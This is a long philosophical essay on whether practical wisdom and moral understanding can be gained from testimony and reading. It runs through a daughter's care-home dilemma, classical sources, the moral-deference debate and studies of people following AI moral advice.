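# Can practical wisdom be learned from testimony and from reading about other lives?

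## The question: wisdom from books or from living

Practical wisdom, which the Greeks called *phronesis*, is reliable good judgement about how to live and what to do in particular situations, together with acting on it. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about how people acquire it. One old view is that it takes years of living, in which people act, make mistakes and see the results. Another is that people can learn much of it from testimony, meaning what others say or write. The dispute bears on what history, memoirs and novels are good for, and on whether anyone can be wise about a situation they have only read about.

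Suppose a woman must decide whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. He has told her plainly that he does not want to go. She has never faced anything like this, but she has read a hundred accounts by people who have, in memoirs, interviews and long posts on carers' forums. Some of the writers moved a parent and regretted it, and others regretted waiting. By now she can probably guess how the next account will go. It is unclear whether all this reading has made her wiser about her own father or only better informed about other people's parents.

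### Wisdom and the kinds of knowing

The definition of practical wisdom above stays close to Aristotle's. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes it as a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to human goods. The wise person deliberates well about the good life in general, not just about health or strength. Modern definitions keep most of this. Jason Swartwood defines practical wisdom as the virtue that lets a person reliably decide well how to live, all things considered, a definition reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026).

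Grimm (2014) argues in *Wisdom* that a wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. The second kind of knowledge is easy to overlook. Grimm's example is a man who rightly thinks that a loving marriage matters but wrongly thinks he has one, while his selfishness is eroding it. The daughter would make a similar mistake if she weighed safety against familiar surroundings correctly but didn't notice how much her own exhaustion was influencing her judgment.

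Not everyone accepts that wisdom includes acting on what one knows. Dennis Whitcomb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports, imagines a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well but wants only to stay in his room. Whitcomb would gladly take his advice and call him wise. The usual reply is that someone who knows how to live well but does not care to live that way has missed the point of knowing it. The disagreement matters here because good advice is what a well-read person might most plausibly offer. If Whitcomb is right, the daughter could be wise about care homes even if she never picks up the phone.

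Several different things also go by the name of knowledge. Knowing that is knowledge of facts: the daughter knows that the home has a free room and that her father has twice left the gas on. Knowing how is ability, such as being able to raise the subject with him without a row. She could have plenty of the first and hardly any of the second. Understanding why is a grasp of reasons, in her case of why his refusal counts, and how much it still counts once he can no longer follow what he is refusing. (The philosopher Alison Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities to follow, give and extend moral explanations.)

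Testimony is a way of gaining knowledge, not a separate kind of knowledge. Someone who believes a thing because a person in a position to know told her has secondhand knowledge, which rests on that person's knowledge rather than on her own grasp of the grounds. For example, if a nurse tells a woman that her father is no longer safe alone, and she believes it because the nurse would know, that is enough for her to know it too.

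People can learn facts from testimony and reading with little trouble, but it is less clear that they can gain abilities and understanding that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers define wisdom in terms of understanding, partly because a person who had only other people's word for how to live would seem neither wise nor much use as an adviser. Other epistemologists think that understanding is a form of knowledge. If so, the difference between learning facts from others and gaining understanding from them may be smaller than it looks.

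### Against books

Aristotle observes that young people become geometers and mathematicians but do not seem to become practically wise. He reasons that practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as universals, and that people become familiar with particulars through experience, which takes time. For example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance.

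Books can also supply particulars, so this is not yet an argument against them. "Chicken is wholesome" is about as particular as the example requires, and a reader of a hundred accounts may well know more particulars than a person who has moved one parent. Aristotle adds the missing step at the end of the same chapter, where he says that we perceive the last particular, the thing to be done here and now, much as we see that the figure in front of us is a triangle. None of the accounts the daughter has read is about her father, so she has to see for herself whether he is frightened or merely stubborn.

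Aristotle also suggests in passing that young people have no conviction about the first principles of subjects that rest on experience, and "merely use the proper language". This may be a more serious problem, because a well-read novice can sound exactly like someone who knows. The daughter could talk about guilt and relief in phrases she has absorbed from people who felt both, and neither she nor her listeners could easily tell how much she understood.

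In Book 10 of the same work, Aristotle criticizes the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric and politics, for supposing that people can learn to make laws by collecting well-regarded ones and choosing the best. He objects that the choosing is what takes judgement. He compares this with medicine, granting that textbooks set out treatments and even sort patients into classes. But he doubts that studying them makes anyone a doctor, and he thinks they are useful only to people who already have experience.

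The daughter's hundred accounts are a collection in this sense. One of them very likely fits her father closely, but it is hard to know which. But Aristotle soon softens the verdict. He says that readers without practice will not judge rightly unless they have a natural gift, "though they may perhaps become more intelligent in such matters". He also closes the *Ethics* by proposing to study a collection of constitutions himself. He objects to reading only when it replaces practice.

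Aristotle also did not think experience was enough by itself. In *The Labors of Wisdom*, Jagannathan (2017) argues that, for Aristotle, wisdom must start from experience, which people get from being well brought up and acting accordingly, but that the wise person also understands what makes noble actions noble. That insight comes partly from ethical inquiry, and it guides deliberation where experience no longer can. Grimm observes that almost everyone who reaches old age has wide experience of life, but far fewer of them are wise. People also draw the wrong lessons from experience, like the man who concludes from one bad break-up that he should never trust anyone again.

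Plato used the medical example before Aristotle, in the *Phaedrus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914). Socrates imagines a man who tells two physicians that he can warm or cool a body and make people vomit, and that he is therefore a doctor and can train others. They ask whether he also knows whom to treat, when, and how much. He does not, and he expects his pupils to work that out by themselves. The physicians would think him crazy for believing that reading something in a book had made him a doctor. Socrates says the man knows only the preliminaries of medicine.

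A little later Socrates describes what a student of public speaking would need to get past the preliminaries. The student learns from lectures what types of people there are and what kind of speech moves each. He must then be able to recognise those types in the people he meets, or the lectures will be no use to him. This is close to Aristotle's point about perception, but Plato's Socrates puts more emphasis on also having the lectures, because a speaker with a good eye and no systematic knowledge would be working by mere routine.

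The better-known attack in Plato's *Phaedrus* is on writing itself. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents letters to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. The king replies that writing will weaken memory, since people will rely on marks outside themselves, and that it will give pupils "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". They will read a great deal without instruction and think they know it. Socrates adds that written words are like painted figures, because a reader who questions them gets the same answer every time, and that they cannot be adapted to each reader.

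This second complaint applies to a memoir but not to a conversation with the person who wrote it. The daughter can ask a friend who moved her own mother, "But what if he had been calmer in the evenings?", and get an answer. So Plato's complaint applies only to written testimony, and it leaves open whether the friend's answers could make her wise. His complaint about false appearances is harder to limit to writing, because a hundred conversations could produce the same overconfidence as a hundred books.

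A story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic from ancient China, implies that wisdom cannot be learned from a friend either. Duke Huan is reading the words of dead sages when Bian, a wheelwright working below the hall, tells him that he is reading the dregs of the men of old. The duke threatens to put him to death unless he can explain himself. Bian replies that if he chips too slowly the chisel slides, and if he goes too fast it jams. He can feel the right way in his hand, but he has never managed to explain it to his son, so at seventy he still makes the wheels himself. Presumably the son could stand at the bench and ask his father anything, but he still did not learn the skill.

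De Reu and Hong (2019), in *What is the Wheelwright Bian Story About?*, think the usual reading of the story, that nobody can put skill into words, ignores its context. Eight of the *Zhuangzi*'s twenty uses of the word for "books" are in the story's chapter, which is largely about how to rule. De Reu and Hong read the chapter as a polemic against rulers who take guidance from political writings and so busy themselves with matters they should leave to ministers, such as rewards and punishments, or even humaneness. They still find in Bian's speech the claim that books cannot convey what matters most, but they think this claim supports a political argument and is not a general theory of skill.

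De Reu and Hong also notice that Bian tells the duke quite a lot. "Not slow, not fast" points a listener in the right direction, though it is not a full set of instructions. Similarly, the daughter might learn from testimony that there will be a time to speak to her father and that she should watch for it, even though she cannot learn from it when that time will be.

The daughter also gets much less feedback than the wheelwright. He finds out within seconds that he has struck badly, and he has thousands more strokes to come. She will move her father once, or not at all, and will never see how the other choice would have gone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matt Stichter, who thinks of wisdom as a skill, has discussed the worry that skills need feedback, while it is hard to find out whether one is getting things right morally. If that is so, living through a decision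 may teach less than Bian's story suggests, and experience would have less of an advantage over reading.

### For learning from others

Aristotle denies that the young can be wise, but he also tells his readers to heed the undemonstrated sayings of experienced, older and practically wise people no less than demonstrations. He thinks experience has given such people an eye, so that they see correctly. By this reasoning, the daughter does well to listen to an old neighbour who says "don't leave it until winter" and cannot explain why.

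But the neighbour is the one who has the eye, and nothing in the passage implies that the listener acquires one by listening. Aristotle soon asks why anyone should bother to become wise if obeying a wise person would do just as well. People who want to be healthy, after all, do what the doctor tells them rather than study medicine. Part of his answer is that wisdom is worth having for its own sake. He also holds that a good person has to do the right thing from choice and because of what the act is, which somebody merely following instructions may not manage. A person can therefore follow good advice without being wise, even if they choose the same care home a wise person would.

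The Greek historian Polybius defends secondhand experience more wholeheartedly in his *Histories*, written in the second century BCE. He opens with a common claim of earlier historians, that history is a training for political life and that recalling the catastrophes of others is the best way, or the only one, to learn to bear changes of fortune with dignity. Later in Book 1, he argues that people can reform themselves through their own errors or through other people's. Their own errors teach the lesson more strikingly but bring danger and pain, so he says people should always learn from the errors of others when they can. He concludes that the best education for real life is the experience gained from studying serious history. The classics blog Laudator Temporis Acti reprints this argument in Ian Scott-Kilvert's translation in *Learning from the Mistakes of Others* (2021).

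Polybius calls what the reader gains experience, which Aristotle would dispute. Still, his argument that reading spares us the pain of our own errors is a good one, and it applies especially to the daughter, since much of the pain of her errors would fall on her father. But Polybius also concedes that our own errors are more striking. The reader's lesson is therefore weaker, and he does not show that it is strong enough to change what a person does. His intended readers are also preparing for public life, and will presumably have some practical experience to connect the lessons to. On this reading, his view is close to Aristotle's.

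Grimm suggests that experience teaches people what different possibilities are like, and so how to weigh them. For example, someone who dreads losing his job may lose it and find that he can struggle through and that there were worse things to lose. Old people, wise or not, can pass on this kind of evidence to people who have not had the experience. If thirty writers dreaded the first night after the move but found the third month harder, the daughter has a reason to revise her own fears, and her father did not have to suffer for her to learn this.

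### The argument from secondhand knowledge

The complaints against books come from different places and are about different things. Put together, they make an argument:

1. Wisdom needs five things: true moral beliefs, understanding of why they are true, knowledge of what the relevant experiences are like, an eye for what matters in a situation, and judgement corrected by results and carried into action.
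2. Text supplies only reports and depictions of other lives.
3. Reports and depictions cannot supply all five.
4. So text alone cannot make anyone wise.

The daughter needs all five. She needs to be right about what she owes her father, and to understand why she owes it, so that she can cope when his condition changes and the old answer no longer fits. She needs some idea of what it is like for him to wake in a strange room, and of what it will be like for her to have put him there. She has to notice what matters, for instance that he refuses the home only when his son is present. She also needs judgement corrected by past results, and enough resolve to act on it.

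One could dispute the first premise. Whitcomb would remove the part about action, and a person might be wise about grief without knowing how it feels. In the second premise, "reports" has to cover the reasons people give as well as the events they relate. A writer who explains why she overrode her mother's wishes tells the reader more than that she did so, and the argument would be too easy if it left her explanation out.

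The word "alone" is also important to the conclusion. The daughter has known her father all her life, and she has been frightened, ashamed and wrong about people before. She draws on that experience when she reads. No human reader has ever learned from text alone, though a language model, an AI system trained first to predict text, comes much closer.

Most of the dispute is over premise 3. The premise is true if text fails to supply even one of the five items, so a defender of books has to show that text can supply them all. But a small gap would matter little if a few weeks of ordinary life could close it. It matters more which items text fails to supply and how badly, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a moral belief as for a trained eye. Premise 3 therefore has to be assessed item by item. True moral beliefs are the natural place to start, because a belief is the easiest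 of the five to state in a sentence and pass on to someone else.

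## Being told what is right: moral testimony and deference

Suppose a sensible friend tells the daughter, without giving a reason, that it would be wrong to move her father against his will. If the friend is right and the daughter believes her, the daughter has a true moral belief. Nobody would object if she took the friend's word for the care home's visiting hours, but many philosophers think there is something odd about accepting a moral verdict the same way, even from someone who is likely to be right.

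### Eleanor and her friend

A standard example comes from a 2009 article by Alison Hills. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, repeats it to dispute the lesson drawn from it. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy and reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

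Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a statement like the friend's "pure moral testimony" because it gives a verdict without reasons. Someone who accepts it on trust defers to the speaker. No one would object if Eleanor asked her friend whether animals suffer, or if she took moral advice and thought critically about it. But it is odd for her to let her friend's judgement on the moral question replace her own.

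This is a puzzle because Eleanor seems to gain knowledge by deferring, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with that. Hills points out that the puzzle assumes that there is moral knowledge, that testimony can pass it on, and that knowledge is always worth having. Denying that there is any moral knowledge is a drastic solution, and it doesn't fit the complaint about Eleanor's deference. If there were no moral truths, and no moral beliefs with better support than others, she should stop making moral judgements altogether, but her critics want her to make her own.

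It is also hard to deny that testimony can pass on moral knowledge. Some moral knowledge may be know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and Hills grants that it is hard to learn from an explanation how to be kind without being patronising. But the claim that one should be kind and not patronising is an ordinary proposition, which a person can learn by being told it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, finds few defenders of the view that deference can never give moral knowledge.

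The puzzle also depends on people finding moral deference odd, which philosophers had mostly judged from their own reactions. Andow (2019), in *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, surveyed 301 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each answered questions about one subject: whether a painting is large, whether a painting is beautiful, or whether an action is immoral. They rated whether it is legitimate to rely solely on a friend's word, and whether someone who did so would know the answer. They also rated firsthand experience in the same way.

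In Andow's study, the average rating for knowledge from a friend's word, on a scale from −100 to 100, was 47 when the subject was size and −22 when it was morality. For firsthand experience, the averages were 46 and 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So respondents doubted that people can get moral knowledge from a friend's word, but did not doubt moral knowledge in general. This challenges Hills's view that people who defer can have knowledge but lack something else. Andow allows that his respondents may not have separated knowledge from understanding. They also read only that a friend had called "a particular action" immoral, without learning what the action was, which would make anyone hesitate to claim knowledge.

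### Finding someone to trust

Andow also asked participants how common disagreement and deception are in each domain. They thought both were more common in moral matters, and each belief accounted for about 35% of the gap between morality and size in the legitimacy ratings. The two shares overlap, so they do not add up to 70%. Neither belief explained the gap in the knowledge ratings.

Philosophers call people who think something is wrong with moral deference "pessimists". One of the pessimists' arguments is that there are no accredited moral experts, and the people who might qualify disagree with each other. Sarah McGrath, whose argument Sliwa discusses, adds that we can't check an adviser's moral record without relying on our own moral judgements.

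Hills replies that Eleanor needs only someone who is right about this question, not about everything. Sliwa notes that people accept mathematical testimony even though the only way to check a mathematician is with more mathematics. Eleanor also has no independent check on her own judgment, so the lack of one can't be a reason for her to prefer her own verdict.

Howell removes the difficulty by imagining Google Morals, an app that answers any moral question. He thinks that even if everyone knew the app was reliable, there would be something wrong with a person who simply looked up whether to eat a steak. He also imagines someone with moral amnesia who discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong and readopts the belief for that reason. The amnesiac has no grounds to suspect his former self of lying, but his deference still seems problematic.

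Sliwa is an optimist, meaning that she sees no special problem with moral testimony, but she grants that the worry about experts has some force in Eleanor's case. Thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about eating meat, and another equally reliable friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. If experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner faces the same problem, so the problem comes from controversy rather than from morality.

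This is quite a large concession for anyone who hopes to learn right and wrong from books. The hundred writers the daughter has read presumably disagree about when a child may overrule a parent, and she can't settle the question by arbitrarily choosing one to believe.

### Rights, credit and character

Other pessimists grant that the adviser is reliable but still object to deferring. Robert Hopkins, as Hills reports, suggests that people have a right to a moral belief only if they are aware of the reasons that make it true. He means this as a moral requirement, so Eleanor might have all the evidence she needs and still not be entitled to the belief.

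Such a requirement may put someone else at risk. If the daughter has good reason to think that her friend judges the matter better than she does, but ignores the friend because she cannot reconstruct the reasons, her father bears the risk. David Enoch's defence of deference starts from this kind of risk. According to Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they should defer when they reasonably believe that this will make their moral beliefs more accurate. Knutzen is a moderate pessimist, but he agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless.

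Hills has a different objection, about the credit a person deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the dutiful shopkeeper's action has moral worth, meaning that he does the right thing for the right reasons. Hills imagines a third who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so she thinks it lacks moral worth too.

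Julia Markovits disagrees. In her example, which Hills reports, a doctor has good evidence for a medicine and so has good reason to prescribe it. Once she tells her patient to take it, he has good reason to do so, and if he acts on that reason he has surely done the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that this makes it hard to distinguish the patient from the doctor, who has an expertise that he lacks. Both points seem correct, since the patient acts well but doesn't know enough to prescribe medicine himself. Being wise depends more on having that kind of expertise than on deserving credit for acting well.

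Howell is also a pessimist, but he doesn't accept the argument about reasons. In his example, Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, and she may have forgotten where she learned that. She got her belief through deference, but she acts on the belief itself. Sliwa finds the concern with credit a little strange, like asking whether a poor swimmer gets full credit for shouting to a friend to jump in after a drowning child.

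Howell thinks the real problem lies in the character of the person who defers. His example is Gary, who wants to do right but doesn't trust his own judgement, so he consults an app called Google Morals every time. If the app tells Gary to give money away and he does, the gift reflects a virtue, his wish to have correct moral beliefs, but it doesn't reflect generosity. A generous person also feels good about giving and is reliably moved to do it, and Gary's belief that he should give guarantees neither.

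Gary would not necessarily be better off if he could explain himself, either. Howell invents Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his premises from the app and reasons faultlessly from them. Ursula is bad at explaining things, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should. Ursula seems more admirable than Urkel, and Howell takes this as evidence that people who defer lack more than the six explanatory and inferential abilities that Hills says make up moral understanding.

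Hills replies that a belief can be cut off from feeling and motive however a person came by it. Someone might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. People can also be told that they ought to help and feel moved to do so. A true belief taken on trust might even be a first step towards a better character. Hills seems right about a single belief. If the friend tells the daughter that she has started to bully her father, the remark will probably hurt, because she already loves him and thinks bullying is wrong. Howell's objection is stronger in the case of Gary, who takes every moral belief from the app.

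### The case for asking

Sliwa thinks that examples like Eleanor's make moral testimony look more unusual than it is. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's family, which is less wealthy than Tom's, has offered to pay less than half of the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for more. In another, Anna, a journalist, is about to leave on a dangerous reporting trip and can't decide whether dodging her family's questions about it would amount to lying. In each case they ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and it seems fine for them to accept the answer.

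Sliwa points out that Tom and Sara may know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay and still wonder whether it is reasonable to ask, so their question is not really about other people's feelings. They have two good reasons to trust the friend over themselves. They stand to save money, which may bias them, and the friend may be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

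Hills would say that people like Tom and Sara treat what they are told as advice to weigh for themselves, rather than deferring to it. Sliwa answers that perhaps they should not weigh it, since the self-interest that made them ask could also lead them to explain the answer away.

These cases may seem less troubling than Eleanor's because of their wording, since "unfair" and "lying" describe an action as well as judging it. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, observe that people are less uneasy about someone who accepts on trust that an action is wrong because it is unjust than about someone who accepts only that it is wrong. A friend who tells Anna "that would be lying" has given her part of the reason along with the verdict.

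At the other extreme, a man called Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child even though it would ruin his new suit. Sliwa agrees that this is bizarre, but she thinks it is Sam's ignorance that is disturbing, and that someone who really doesn't know should ask.

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, sees nothing wrong with moral deference and complains that even its defenders treat it as a fault they must explain or excuse. Even if everyone had the same capacity to work out what is right, some people would have developed it further than others, and grown children usually still have something to learn from their elders. In his example, a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview. The host has a tiny apartment and does not know whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks Gina, who he knows is a model of generosity,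 and she says that a bed at a friend's place would be perfectly good.

Sreenivasan stipulates that the host accepts this purely because Gina is reliable. But Gina also tells him to offer his own floor, so that the cousin won't feel unwanted. It is hard to write a natural conversation in which a good adviser gives only a verdict, and this may be partly why ordinary advice seems so much less troubling than Google Morals.

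Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, agrees that testimony can give moral knowledge, but argues that accepting bad testimony does not excuse a person who acts wrongly because of it. She describes Carl, a member of a Mafia "family" who believes that loyalty is the only important moral value. He kills a shop owner who refuses to pay for protection, and sincerely believes it is his duty. Harman holds that Carl is still to blame, because he cares too little about not killing innocent people.

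This creates a difficulty for Harman. If testimony can justify true moral beliefs, it can presumably also justify false ones, and people are not to blame for acting on justified beliefs. She tentatively suggests that anyone who hears false moral testimony always has other evidence against it, so the false belief is never justified. If Harman is right, the daughter may learn from her friend what she owes her father, but she can't use the friend's advice as an excuse if it turns out to be wrong.

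### A reason to think again

A more cautious use of testimony would avoid many of the pessimists' objections. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the view that other people's verdicts never give someone good reason to form a moral judgement but sometimes give her good reason to revise one. Suppose a diner quickly calculates his share of the bill as £17.88, but the nine others at the table all get £17.99. Their answers should make him doubt his arithmetic. Used this way, moral testimony is evidence about how well a person has responded to the evidence she already had.

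If the daughter has concluded that she may overrule her father, and several people she respects disagree, she could become less sure without adopting their opinion. She formed her judgement herself, with whatever understanding and feeling she has, and she can hold it less confidently without taking on a belief from anyone else. However, Lee and colleagues tentatively conclude that moral testimony does not play this role in all the circumstances where ordinary testimony does, which may count against the view.

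Books suit this use well. A reader cannot confirm that each of a hundred strangers is reliable, but she can notice how many of them were once as certain as she is and later changed their minds. Noticing this helps someone like Eleanor less, because she has no judgement to revise, and the daughter will have to decide at some point.

### What people do with a verdict

Philosophers argue about whether people should defer on moral questions. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated whether they do in three online studies of UK adults, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. The advice came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, and concerned everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would fetch $300 online.

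In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice, and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Some saw only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice, and the researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers that were about 13 points more selfish. Whether they thought the adviser was human made no detectable difference, although they rated the human as more reliable.

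The second study tested whether people follow an adviser because of its record. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a system called "AdviceAI", and then answered again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the system to be useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this version far lower than the good one, at −33 versus 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. But both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, and the useless one changed people's answers just as much.

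This could mean that people ignored the adviser and considered the reasons, which is what most philosophers would want. The third study tested this by advising all 663 participants to act selfishly. One group also got plausible reasons, another got only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and the last got absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

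Advice with plausible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Across those two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale where 50 was fully altruistic. Advice with absurd reasons backfired and moved people about 7 points toward altruism. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, if it seems good enough. They also report that Krügel and colleagues independently found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing a life.

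The evidence for deference is a little weaker than this suggests. The restatement in the laptop case mentioned that the machine could fetch $300 online, which is the main reason to sell it there. Once the recommendation drew participants' attention to that price, they may have worked out the argument themselves. The study could also have missed a small benefit from giving good reasons. Still, if people were carefully weighing arguments, good ones would probably have helped noticeably.

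Participants in the third study mostly denied that the recommendation itself was a reason to change their answers. Andow's respondents also thought it improper to rely on a friend's moral verdict. People apparently disapprove of moral deference but defer anyway, so a reader may be wrong about which of her moral opinions she has thought through.

### Having the answer and being wise

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with moral deference. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism about it but thinks that the main explanations of what is wrong, which appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, all fail. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, argues that there is no distinctive puzzle. But Hills, Howell, Sliwa and Harman all accept that a person can come to know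 a moral truth by being told it. Readers can therefore get true moral beliefs from text, at least when they have reason to trust the writer and equally trustworthy people are not divided on the question.

This does not make the reader wise, and the optimists' own examples suggest why. They always involve a second person who can see what the first cannot. Gina knows what generosity requires, and the host knows to ask Gina. Sliwa defends testimony as a sensible resource for people with biases and limited discernment, and she grants that a perfect moral agent would not need it. Realising that one's judgement is compromised and picking the right friend to ask takes some self-knowledge, which may well be part of wisdom. But the host still won't know what to do when another cousin arrives with a different problem.

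Knutzen thinks how people sustain a moral belief matters much more than how they form it. If someone learns from a friend that hunting Arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, and twenty years later can still cite only the friend, that is disappointing. It would be fine if the belief were about how far the foxes range. Someone who defers once in an emergency can still think the matter through later. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues that the value of understanding is no reason to avoid using moral testimony in a continuing inquiry.

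Sliwa makes a related point about trainees learning to read X-rays. They do well to ask a supervisor about the difficult ones, and by asking they may gradually get better at reading those alone. For that to happen, they have to learn something from the supervisor besides the diagnosis.

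## Understanding why: can reasons be passed on?

If the supervisor says "it's pneumonia, because of this shadow" instead of just "it's pneumonia," the trainee may learn something that helps her with the next X-ray. Similarly, the daughter's friend could tell her why it would be wrong to move her father, and many of the hundred writers explain why they acted as they did. If the daughter believes a correct explanation, she knows the reason, but it is less clear that she understands it.

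### Six abilities

Hills gives an unusually exact account of the difference. Take a moral claim p and the reason q that makes it true. For the daughter, p might be that it would be wrong to move her father this winter, and q that he still understands what he is refusing. Suppose both are correct. To understand why p, she has to believe p and believe that q is the reason for it. She also has to be able, in the right circumstances, to do six things:

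1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p. When her friend talks her through it, she sees what her father's grasp of the choice has to do with whether she may overrule him.
2. Explain why p in her own words, for example to a brother who thinks that safety settles the matter.
3. Infer p from q. If she learned only that her father still understands the choice, she could work out that moving him would probably be wrong.
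4. Infer a similar claim p′ from a similar reason q′. On learning that he still follows what happens to his money, she concludes that it would be wrong to take over his bank account.
5. Supply q when someone gives her p. If the friend says only that moving him would be wrong, she can say why.
6. Supply q′ when someone gives her p′. If the friend says only that taking over the account would be wrong, she can say why that is, too.

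Suppose she has merely memorised the sentence "It would be wrong to move him, because he still understands what he is refusing." She can supply the reason when given the verdict, and vice versa. She may even seem to explain it in her own words if she swaps a few of them, and "He knows his own mind" would probably satisfy her brother. It is harder to say whether she can follow the explanation, because she might know what every word means and still not see why his understanding of the choice should matter so much.

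But the sentence doesn't cover the bank account, and it won't help much next year if he understands the choice in the mornings but not in the evenings. New cases are therefore the best test of whether she understands the explanation or only remembers it.

Hills makes the same point about Eleanor. In a fuller version of the example, Eleanor's friend Mary, who has thought a lot about vegetarianism, tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor now knows why it is wrong, but she still can't say whether it would be wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers had treated better.

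Hills argues that understanding is more like know-how than like knowledge of a fact, because it consists of abilities. Telling people things does not usually give them know-how, so they have to develop moral understanding through practice. Some philosophers think that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, but Hills replies that even they accept that it is hard to pass on in words, which is what matters for testimony.

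### Are these the right abilities?

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes a woman, Julie, who seems to understand morality very well but cannot explain it. Julie is kind and honest, and she reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters in the situation. If someone asks her why it was right to help, she shrugs and says it would have been unkind not to. She can still be a good adviser. When a friend is dreading a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, Julie asks questions until the friend notices what she had overlooked and sees what to do.

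Sliwa takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, whether through reasoning, perception, imagination, feeling or testimony. She gives the example of George Orwell, who watched an execution in Burma. On the way to the gallows the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell suddenly saw, without reasoning his way to it, what was wrong with killing a healthy, conscious man. Sliwa thinks that even the most detailed testimony cannot match the richness of what he saw. That seems right, but Orwell's description of the prisoner avoiding the puddle has some of the same effect on readers who have never seen an execution.

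Julie suggests that a person can have moral understanding without Hills's abilities. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that a person can understand why an action is wrong and still lack an important kind of moral understanding. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. The manager can explain that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who need the medicine, but he doesn't see its being wrong as a reason not to do it.

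Dishaw argues that the manager may not care, but that he has also failed to understand something, because he never concludes that he should not raise the price. Dishaw compares him with a second manager who reaches that conclusion but gives in to temptation, which is a failure of motivation.

Dishaw thinks that moral understanding often consists in seeing how a consideration bears on what to do, so people who get the answer wrong can still have some. He returns to Anna, the journalist, and supposes that she carefully weighs her family's worry about the trip against the wrong of deceiving them, and mistakenly decides to lie. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, but she clearly understands a good deal about her situation. Her colleague Xavier understands less than she does, because although he knows why it is usually wrong to cause people anxiety, he gives no weight to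 his own family's anxiety when deciding what to tell them.

Dishaw's view fits the daughter's problem better than Hills's list does. She can already explain why a parent's refusal and his safety matter, but she finds it hard to judge how much each should count this winter. Practice seems at least as necessary for that judgment as for giving explanations.

### Is understanding just more knowledge?

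Sliwa holds, roughly, that understanding is just a large amount of knowledge. If she is right, people could perhaps pass it on by saying enough. She thinks that Mary and Eleanor are in the same state of mind, but Mary knows more. Mary can distinguish many ways in which farming might be cruel, such as crowded stalls, unsuitable food or taking animals from their young, and she knows which of them actually occur. Eleanor has only a vague idea of animals being in pain or hungry. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also holds that understanding why an action is wrong amounts to knowing why it is wrong.

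Hills argues against this with an example. A school receives a batch of wildly inaccurate history textbooks, and one pupil gets, by chance, the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil doesn't know why Stalin was evil, because she could so easily have read something false, but does understand why. Sliwa replies that the pupil has shown she is capable of moral understanding, which doesn't mean she has achieved it in this case. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why.

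Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, raises a more serious objection. Someone could tell him that the key to a mathematical proof is that one element is divisible by another. He could believe this and every further explanation, and still not see how the theorem depends on the divisibility. Accepting statements, however many, does not seem to be enough to see the connection.

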